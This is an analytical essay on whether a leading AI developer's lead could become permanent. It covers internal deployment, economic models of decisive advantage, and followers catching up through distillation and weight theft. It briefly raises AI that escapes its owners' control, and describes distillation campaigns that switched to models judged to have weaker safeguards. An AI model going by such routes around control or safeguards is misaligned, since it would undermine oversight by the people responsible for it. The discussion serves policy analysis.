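Developers already use new models internally before they sell them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. They think these periods have since become shorter, though companies often do not publish the dates. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and then gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as other models that seem to have been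 used internally before release.

None of this shows that companies are holding models back to slow their rivals' research. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and further improvements to GPT-4 before releasing it, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Withholding a model might affect rivals the same way whatever the motive, but a company that does so for safety reasons will probably release the model once better safeguards are in place.

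*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes models that a company uses for sensitive work, such as research, from models that it has not released. If a company does its research with a model that anyone can buy, its rivals can do the same. Only an unreleased model lets it do research with a better model than its rivals can buy. Delaney and colleagues also cite a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, which suggests that a company could give up less revenue by selling to everyone except its competitors, if it can tell who they are.

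Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 17 thought that companies or governments would increasingly reserve their most advanced coding and research models for themselves. Competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews and scarce computing power in 10, since chips that serve customers cannot also run research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power could replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, which would make research a better use of chips than serving most customers. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue similarly in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies will find the competitive advantages of automating scarce expertise too valuable to give up.

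The strongest objection is that companies need the money from releasing their models. Financial pressure to release came up in ten of Field and colleagues' interviews, and a startup founder pointed out that developers have to raise another $20 billion a year and show investors growing revenue. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, gave a simpler reason to doubt that companies were hiding much better models: "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Tom Davidson agreed that secrecy was costly then, but thought it might become normal once AI was doing most of the research.

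Kokotajlo had already answered the objection about money by noting that DeepMind lost something like a billion dollars a year and survived on its parent company's money. Developers now spend far more than that, so the precedent is weak for a company that wants to stay silent for five years, but it is stronger for one that needs only the few months the window would last. A company could also sell smaller models trained on the outputs of its best one, as another interview participant expected, and keep much of its income while the best model stayed private.

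### Revenue that buys chips

The best model attracts customers, their money pays for chips, and the chips help build the next model. Unlike secrecy, this could make a follower take longer than the leader did to make the same progress. In the milder case in the previous section, a follower with half the leader's chips loses three and a half months in a year. If it started three months behind, it would end the year six and a half months behind, measured in the leader's progress.

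Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, and attribute its growth largely to coding and other tasks that agents do. But they say that freely available models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same tasks. Competition from these models could force the leader to cut its prices, even if its own models remained better.

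Customers can also leave as quickly as they came. *AI's endless game of thrones* (Axios, April 2026) reported that OpenAI's coding product had rapidly closed the gap with Anthropic's, and that OpenAI had missed its targets for users and revenue only months earlier. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT departments were avoiding long commitments so that they could switch suppliers. If customers buy whichever AI model is best each quarter, the feedback in Arthur's model is missing, and the leading company will earn more revenue but that revenue will do little to protect its lead.

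The best objection is that some followers do not depend on AI revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend an average of up to $185 billion each in 2026, nearly three times Anthropic's annualised revenue. Some of that money pays for chips that Anthropic and OpenAI rent, but Google and Meta can use advertising profits to buy chips for their own models even when those models sell badly. The feedback from revenue to chips is more dangerous for a follower that depends on revenue from its models.

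A leader may also earn its revenue too late to spend it on new chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, at recent rates of growth, chipmakers would take about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. A leader that earned a fortune during a three-month window could not turn most of it into new chips in that time. It could try to outbid others for existing chips, but many of these are committed under long contracts. Revenue therefore matters more in the years before research is automated, or if progress afterwards is slow enough for new chips to arrive.

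### Staff and capital

Kokotajlo's review adds that a leader benefits because people want to join and fund the project they think is winning. The hiring advantage should matter most before AI takes over the research. Davidson told Transformer that the number of top human researchers behind the biggest innovations might be only in "double digits". If so, a leader that attracted ten more of them could noticeably slow its rivals while speeding itself up.

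But followers can attract staff too, if they pay enough. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million in 2025 to lure important researchers from its competitors. When a follower hires from the leader, the leader loses a good researcher and the follower gains someone who knows how the leader works. Being ahead may make a company more vulnerable to such hiring, because its staff have the most valuable knowledge.

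Secrecy could also make researchers harder to recruit. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) observes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, partly because publications build their reputation. He thought this motive was probably strongest among the most talented young researchers. A company that stopped publishing to protect its lead might therefore lose some of the people who had created it, though a large enough salary or a share in the company could compensate them for not publishing.

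Automation weakens the leader's advantage in hiring researchers. If millions of AI systems can do the research, hiring one more human researcher makes little difference to either the leader or the follower. The judgment of the few people who decide what the AI works on remains valuable for as long as people make those decisions.

Capital would still matter, because it pays for chips, but investors want to see evidence of a lead. Transformer reports that companies' valuations depend on the belief that they have a technical edge, so hiding their best work is expensive. A leader could show an unreleased model to a few large investors in private, but the more people it convinced, the more likely its rivals would be to hear about it. Investors may also back several developers at once in case they choose the wrong one. That would help followers stay in the race even if everybody agreed on who was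 ahead.

### Using the window

Secrecy, revenue and recruitment might turn a three-month lead into six months or a year, but they give little reason to expect a lead of decades. To keep its advantage beyond the window, the leader would have to stop followers from completing the same path, or obtain something they could not get just by building equally good software.

The second option could mean chips, factories or weapons. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which a software explosion slows after about a thousandfold improvement, and further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. In that case, followers might reach the same software ceiling before the leader had built much. In their "rapid" scenario, the software explosion goes at least a thousand times further, and the resulting technology makes designing and producing chips much faster. The leader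 could then start expanding its industry while followers were still working on their software. Its advantage would last only if that industry kept growing faster than the followers' industry, or if it gave the leader a way to stop them.

To stop followers, a company could lobby for rules that its rivals would struggle to meet, a state could sabotage foreign projects or threaten them with force, and a group of states could agree to limit who may build the most advanced systems. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years. Bostrom recounts that Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union. The American government instead offered, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its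 own bomb in 1949. The United States did not gain lasting control by either route, even though its monopoly lasted sixteen times as long as a three-month head start.

Bostrom gives several reasons why people might hold back, including fear of the risks, moral limits, and conspirators' worry that some of them would later betray the others. War would also have caused enormous losses. He expected these losses to be much smaller for a leader with overwhelming technology, which might be able to disarm its opponents without killing anyone. The American example shows that a leader may decline to use its advantage, but it is weaker evidence about a leader that could do so with few losses.

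A company that came to dominate the economy might also have its assets seized by force. In the discussion hosted by KatjaGrace, Christiano argued that this was more likely than the company starting to seize other people's assets. He thought that very fast changes could still produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano also agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company gaining control of the American government rather than fighting it, with AI to help the company lobby.

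All these routes depend on somebody deciding to act, so the window is a better candidate for a critical juncture than the acceleration itself. The people deciding might know little about their own position. If every developer keeps its best models private, the leader cannot see how far behind the follower is. It might believe it has six months when it has six weeks, or that it is ahead when it is not. A leader that thinks its window is about to close has a reason to act before it can find out whether it needs to hurry.

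## Two models of when a lead becomes permanent

A leader with a few months' advantage could use that time to disable its rivals. It could also try to outgrow them, until its economy was so much larger that catching up in software would no longer help them. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates contests between two economies to see when a head start would keep growing. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) addresses the same question with a simpler argument about growth.

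### The RAND model

Sytsma considers a lead a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening it beyond the follower's ability to respond. A small lead could therefore qualify, but a large lead that is shrinking would not.

The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how much their economies use it. The hardware gap, h, covers the chips, data centers and energy needed to run it. All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so an x of 0.69 means that the leader's technology is twice as good, and an x of 4.6 means that it is a hundred times as good. The income gap, y, uses the same scale. Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

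change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = λz × z + ρ × x − τ × (z − h)

change in h = λh × h + μ × y

λ and β have different meanings here than in the growth model for research. β measures how much a bloc's AI improves through use, ρ how much improvements in AI increase its use, and μ how much extra income goes into extra hardware. The τ term applies only when z is larger than h, meaning the leader lacks the hardware to use as much AI as it wants. In that case h replaces z in the first equation, because a bloc learns only from AI that it runs.

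The most important number is λx. If it is negative, the technology gap shrinks as the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, the gap halves about every five years. If λx is positive, the gap grows, because the leader uses its better AI to make still better AI. The table shows what would happen to a twofold technology lead if nothing but λx affected it.

| λx | Lead after 5 years | Lead after 10 years |
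|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 1.2-fold | 1.04-fold |
| −0.14 | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 0 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.10 | 3.1-fold | 6.6-fold |
| 0.30 | 22-fold | about 1.1 million-fold |
| 0.50 | about 4,600-fold | more than 10^44-fold |

The numbers grow so quickly because x is a logarithm. Each doubling of x squares the ratio between the two blocs' technology, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold.

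### From income to hardware

A lead can also grow while λx is negative, if each gap widens the other. In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, better AI leads to wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI. With plenty of hardware, this feedback outpaces the decay if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. If both gaps would otherwise halve every three and a half years (a λ of −0.2), β and ρ each need to be only a little above 0.2. But a leader that keeps deploying more AI tends to run short of chips.

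A second loop can then take over. Extra income buys hardware, which lets the leader run more AI, learn more from it and earn still more. A hardware shortage would usually slow a leader down, but here it also protects the leader, because the follower is too poor to buy its way out of the same shortage. If investment responds quickly to income, the lead grows when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

Sytsma links μ to the share of output that a bloc puts into AI infrastructure. It ranges from 0.003 (0.3% of GDP a year) to 0.1 (10%, a wartime effort). The next table shows how large β would have to be to satisfy the inequality in two cases. In the first case, the technology and hardware gaps would each halve every 3.5 years without the loop. In the second, the technology gap would halve every 14 years and the hardware gap every 7.

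| μ | β needed if gaps close quickly | β needed if gaps close slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 0.45 |
| 0.03 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | Anything above 0 |

Epoch AI expects the AI industry's spending to approach 1% of world output, which corresponds to the first row. At that level, the loop would be far too weak to sustain itself if followers caught up quickly, but it could sustain itself if they caught up slowly and AI learned a lot from being used. Nobody knows how much AI learns from use, and Sytsma, who found no precedent from which to estimate β, tries values from 0 to 1.

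### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each parameter independently and uniformly from a wide range. The leader's initial advantage lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to income.

The gaps eventually closed in about 20% of the runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A leader that started with the same income as the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to get that far ahead in that time. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its annual hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire output.

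A longer head start had little effect on whether the gap grew. It mainly affected how far the gap got in 20 years.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. Another 80 runs reached it through the loop from income to hardware, and two through the flywheel alone. In a newsletter article also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with a positive λx and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

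The remaining runs, a little over a quarter, were technically diverging but had not reached a hundredfold gap by year 20. Their average income ratio was only 1.3. A leader that is 30% richer after two decades has grown about 1.3 percentage points faster a year, which is an ordinary difference between countries. The follower in such a run seems able to restore the balance, so these runs fit the mathematical test for a decisive economic advantage much better than they fit the definition.

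### How much the assumptions decide

The 39% to 62% figures are shares of simulated runs, not probabilities. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the runs have a positive λx and assume from the start that the technology gap is self-reinforcing. About 78% of those runs should reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of runs with a negative λx. Someone who accepted all the other ranges but put the chance of self-reinforcement at one in four would expect a hundredfold gap in about 24% of cases.

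The top of the range for λx comes from a short calculation. Using Eth and Davidson's work on the software explosion, Sytsma takes software to be growing by 1.4 a year in logarithms, which means that it doubles about every six months. Automating research makes this four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology as a whole, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after everyone else has copied what they can:

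0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53, rounded down to 0.5.

Sytsma cites evidence for the half but none for the quarter. Changing the quarter changes both the upper limit and the share of draws that assume self-reinforcement.

| Share of the speed-up that the leader keeps | Upper limit of λx | Draws with a positive λx |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 26% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 41% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 1.05 | 78% |

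Sytsma also uses the result inconsistently. In the calculation, x grows by about 0.5 a year however large it already is, but the simulations multiply 0.5 by x. At a hundredfold technology gap, x is 4.6, so in the simulations it grows by 2.3 a year. That is more than the 2.1 a year the leader would gain from the assumed speed-up if nothing leaked to the follower.

A flat rate would still turn a twofold lead into a hundredfold one in about eight years, but the speed-up might not last that long. At four times the earlier pace, software would improve by about 2.4 orders of magnitude a year and reach the ceiling Forethought assumes (6 to 16 orders of magnitude) in two and a half to seven years. The follower could then start to close the gap, unless another kind of technology kept the leader advancing. Sytsma's model has no ceiling, though Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap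 grew, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

Sytsma's account leaves it unclear how permanent a lead would be. Sytsma describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" in the opening pages, but says in the conclusion that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent. The simulations stop after 20 years, so they can show that a lead is growing fast but not that it would last for centuries.

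### What the follower could do

Sytsma also tests two responses the follower could make once the leader is five times as rich. Full-stack denial, the more aggressive policy, restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains to slow its research and deployment. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20 in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

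| Policy | Strength | Prevented, with positive λx | Prevented, with negative λx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial didn't prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if λx was positive and 6.9 years if λx was negative. Acting earlier also helped. When λx was positive, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower started early enough.

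Sytsma concludes that a self-reinforcing technology gap is very hard to stop once it is large. But the test makes this result likely, because even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. Only 12% of the positive values in Sytsma's range are smaller than that, so the policy could rarely turn a growing technology gap into a shrinking one. A follower that stole the leader's best model might change λx by much more. The 92.8% figure is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

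The policies also don't fit the real contest well. Full-stack denial closely resembles American controls on chip sales to China, but there the leader is restricting a follower. In the model, the follower has to restrict the leader, which it could do only if the leader depended on it for something essential. Taiwan and the Netherlands could meet that condition much more easily than most countries that are behind in AI.

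### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson starts with a feedback loop in the whole economy. Today, a richer country cannot simply buy more workers, but once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, it can use its output to add more of this labour, which then produces more output. Growth could then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises over time.

He illustrates this with the formula

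Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. The larger Y₀ is, the faster the country grows. As with the two developers in the previous section, the time lead stays the same while the gap in size widens. Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another. At today's growth of about 3% a year, it is 14 years ahead. If both later double their output every two years and stay 14 years apart, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. It would then produce over 99% of their combined output, about the same as in a run that reaches Sytsma's hundredfold gap.

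Whether AI will greatly speed up growth is disputed. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most, while people closer to AI development tend to imagine a much larger increase. If growth rose to only 6% a year, a 14-year lead would make the leader a little over twice as large as the follower, far from dominant.

Davidson then considers four objections, the first of which is trade. Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so if the United States, with about a quarter of world output, tried to grow on its own, the rest of the world could outgrow it. Davidson accepts that his argument requires a country or bloc to have more than half of world output, but he finds that plausible. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United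 States to about 70%. The comparison is generous, because Britain's share rose from about 1% to 8% over four centuries and never came near a majority.

The United States and its allies (the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) already have about 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada left.

The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The United States could not produce advanced chips without machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and replacing them would take a lot of time and money. Davidson is not convinced this would stop a determined leader. He imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of what it was. A leader with over half of world output would still have over half, and if its economy could double at least once a year, it would soon recover. It might also separate from the others gradually, or use the threat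 of a break to get a deal that let it keep growing faster.

This assumes that the break would hurt everyone equally. If the leader produced 60% of world output and lost two thirds of its output, while the others kept trading with each other and lost only one third of theirs, the leader's share would fall to about 43%. Countries that make things nobody else can make therefore have more power than their size suggests, at least until the leader learns to replace what they make.

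### Copying

Davidson finds the third objection, diffusion, the most convincing. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. He thinks merely announcing o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build. Other countries can also distill an AI they pay to use, and take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

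The leader's own companies would make copying harder to prevent. AI would be most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to build better robots in German factories. American companies would compete for this business, and the first generation of robots would be in Germany, where it could build the next. The American government could ban such sales, but a ban would cost American companies money and might drive their customers to Chinese competitors.

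A leader could therefore outgrow the world only by choosing to be temporarily poorer than it could be. Davidson sees two main ways this might happen. A small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to control its trade, or the United States and its allies could extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian regimes could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race.

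Kokotajlo's point about leaks and spying applies here too, since copying may speed up less than research does. If people did the copying and the leader's technology improved a hundred times faster than today, a rival that took a year to understand a new machine would end up with a design a century out of date. But a follower whose AI was six months old might copy far faster than any human engineer, and it would get faster still once the leader's software approached its ceiling. Whether the lead becomes permanent then depends on how much the leader's factories could grow in the meantime. Davidson says he is most unsure about the diffusion part of the argument.

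The fourth objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc if doing so sets a precedent for excluding some of them later. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson finds the objection interesting but thinks it could easily fail. Members of the bloc might share an ideology that makes a later split unlikely, or use AI to make binding promises to each other. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop one half from abandoning the other.

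### Making the lead last

Even a country with 90% of world output might not keep that share. Davidson expects that it would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that other countries would then catch up. The same thing happens to the fast-improving developer in the previous section once its software reaches a ceiling.

He argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could increase its output about a billionfold. Even if countries divided the solar system's resources in proportion to their economies at the time, a leader with 90% of world output would get 90% of them. Other countries could later match the leader's technology, but they would still have far fewer resources.

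This could preserve a lead without creating one. If a country with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of the resources, its share would stay the same. It would get more only if being first gave it a large enough advantage, and Davidson leaves that question open. Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* disagree about how much space matters. One doubts that a single actor would stay dominant, citing radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets. Another guesses that Earth has enough room for growth that a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage without leaving it.

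The argument also depends on the leader keeping what it claims. A country that owned most of the solar system in 2060 would still have to defend it against anyone who later had equally good weapons. Its superior resources would help, as would an agreement among the major powers about who owns what, but such an agreement could just as well divide the resources evenly before anyone claimed them.

### Could a single company do it?

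In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might gain by automating its research before its rivals did and then buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging those rivals. It would then have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined before it lost that monopoly.

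The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. Davidson imagines that the company buys $1 trillion worth and has nine months to expand it. If its machines could copy themselves fast enough to double every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. Reaching $400 trillion would take a little over two years if they doubled every three months, and almost nine years if they doubled once a year.

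An initial doubling time of about a year is more likely. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the last doubling. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder uses government data on what each industry buys from the others and also finds roughly annual doubling if labour were free.

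Davidson originally thought a company was unlikely to manage this right after AGI. He later decided that he should have asked what it could do after a software explosion, when it would have much better AI to design its machines. He now considers success more plausible, though still unlikely. A company would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that helped its rivals, but its government would have strong reasons to step in before a private firm owned half of the world's industry.

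### How much leaks out

Both models depend mostly on how much of the leader's progress reaches the follower, which neither author measures. In Sytsma's model, the amount helps determine whether λx is positive. In Davidson's, it determines whether a country with most of the world's output can pull away from other countries or ends up sharing its technology with them.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates this leakage from the follower's own research:

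follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × capability gap.

In Gan's main example, δ is about 0.106, so copying alone closes about a tenth of the gap each month. A follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from copying the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it got closer.

At that rate, copying would halve a gap in six or seven months. In Sytsma's model, the technology gap takes over two years to halve even with the fastest decay allowed. The two models measure capability differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Sytsma's range may leave out followers who copy very quickly. However, Gan also assumed the figure rather than measuring it, choosing it to match a scenario in which a follower takes a year to catch a leader that has stopped.

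A leader might not benefit from stopping the leaks, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario in which two rival blocs sustain accelerating progress only because advances pass between them. The model uses a number for how much further progress each advance sets off, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. It is below 1 within each bloc and about 1.15 for the two together. In this scenario, a leader that sealed itself off completely would end its own acceleration as well as its rival's.

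### Weapons and control

Neither model includes a military response. Davidson sets aside whether other countries would intervene to stop the leader, and Sytsma does not say whether economic dominance would lead to military dominance. A country with a small economy can still deter attack if it can destroy the attacker's cities with nuclear weapons. A country that was falling behind might also use force, or threaten to, while the gap was still small, especially if its leaders believed they would soon be too weak to resist.

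In their podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why a country with an economy twice as large as its rival's might have a 30-year lead in technology. That would be enough for military dominance and could let the leader disarm a nuclear rival. But the American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and although those three doublings would imply a 90-year lead, American technology is nowhere near that far ahead. Copying and trade have kept the two countries' technology close, and a leader that wanted such a military advantage would have to prevent both.

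Fear of a permanent loss could be dangerous even if mistaken. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn against an all-out race driven by the belief that whoever gets AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend deterrence and a more resilient AI industry, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A follower that expected to survive being second would have less reason to attack the leader's data centers.

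Both models also leave out AI that does not do what its owners want. Sytsma assumes that people can deploy AGI reliably and keep it under control. If they could not, one country's economy might still grow a hundred times larger than the other's, but that country might have no say in how the wealth was used.

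## How followers catch up

Some of the leakage that Sytsma and Davidson don't measure is visible today. Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers, download models that other developers give away, steal files, and work out for themselves how to do what others have shown is possible.

### Papers, staff and rediscovery

A published paper often gives a competent team enough detail to rebuild the result. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, built on that design, a year later. A leader can stop publishing such details. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety as its reasons. But OpenAI could not stop other developers from publishing. In January 2025 DeepSeek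 published a paper describing how it had trained its R1 reasoning model.

Staff who change employers take knowledge with them that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a huge training run from going wrong. They can pass it on in their first few weeks at the new company. The leader can pay people to stay, or make sure that few of them know the whole process. Non-compete clauses give it little protection in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because state law voids them for nearly all employees. Britain allows such clauses, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some of its staff there not to work for competitors for up to a year. That is longer than most recent estimates of how far followers are behind the leader.

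A follower can rediscover a method after learning only that it works, because it can then drop other ideas and concentrate on finding that one. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis built on a machine-learning benchmark, finds that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI had kept o1's full reasoning hidden, so DeepSeek's researchers probably worked out a good deal themselves, though American officials say they also copied. A leader could delay rediscovery by hiding its success, but then it could not sell the product.

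### Distillation

Distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on the answers of a leader's model, transfers some of what the leader's model can do without revealing how the leader built it. The follower needs accounts with the leader, a fairly capable model to train, and chips for the training.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had linked further campaigns to seven Chinese developers, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of them.

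| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half Alibaba's rate if Alibaba's campaign ran for the full three months. The other two companies got Claude's answers less directly. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers, and MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company.

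*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, cautions that such counts are company allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also says that benchmark scores cannot show how much of the gains came from copying and how much from Chinese engineers' own work. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, goes further, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of their strategy. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The advisory is better evidence that copying was widespread than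 of how much copying contributed to any particular model.

Distillation can be very fast. According to SCSP, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so some abilities may have transferred within weeks. However, Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mostly concerns the older Opus models.

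Leaders can check customers' identities, ban suspicious accounts and show only a summary of a model's reasoning. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. These defences have had mixed results. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills, but it switched to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

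Withholding the model has worked better so far. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. A follower that relies on distillation must wait until the leader sells a model, then collect the model's answers and train on them. It can stay close behind this way, but it needs its own research to get ahead.

### Open and stolen weights

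A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Some developers publish their models' weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that developers cannot withdraw the weights afterwards or control who uses them. A follower gets the whole model at once, though usually not its training data.

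A leader can keep its weights private, but it cannot stop a follower from publishing a model trained partly on the leader's answers. A developer that never had a Claude account could gain some of Claude's abilities through such a model.

A follower could also obtain a complete closed model by stealing its weights. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up three terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in under seven hours. A developer that limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed would have about four weeks to notice the theft.

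Thieves can also take code and designs. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while he secretly worked with Chinese companies. IFP, the think tank behind Fist and colleagues' recommendations, wants American defense and intelligence agencies, among others, to agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility.

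Stealing a model gives a follower a one-time gain. The follower still has to run the model on its own chips and build the next one itself. But if the stolen model can do AI research, the follower can use it to do the research this requires.

### How far behind followers are

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months for open models, measured on an index that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. This means that the best open model scores about as well as the best closed model did four months earlier. Open developers may need longer than that to reach today's best models, because the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored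 51, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

The scores are also imprecise. For Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, Epoch AI gives a central score of about 152 and a range from 148 to 159. That range includes the central scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released the same week. Most of the ranges extend further up than down, which suggests that many models probably share some of the error. The comparison may therefore be less uncertain than the individual scores.

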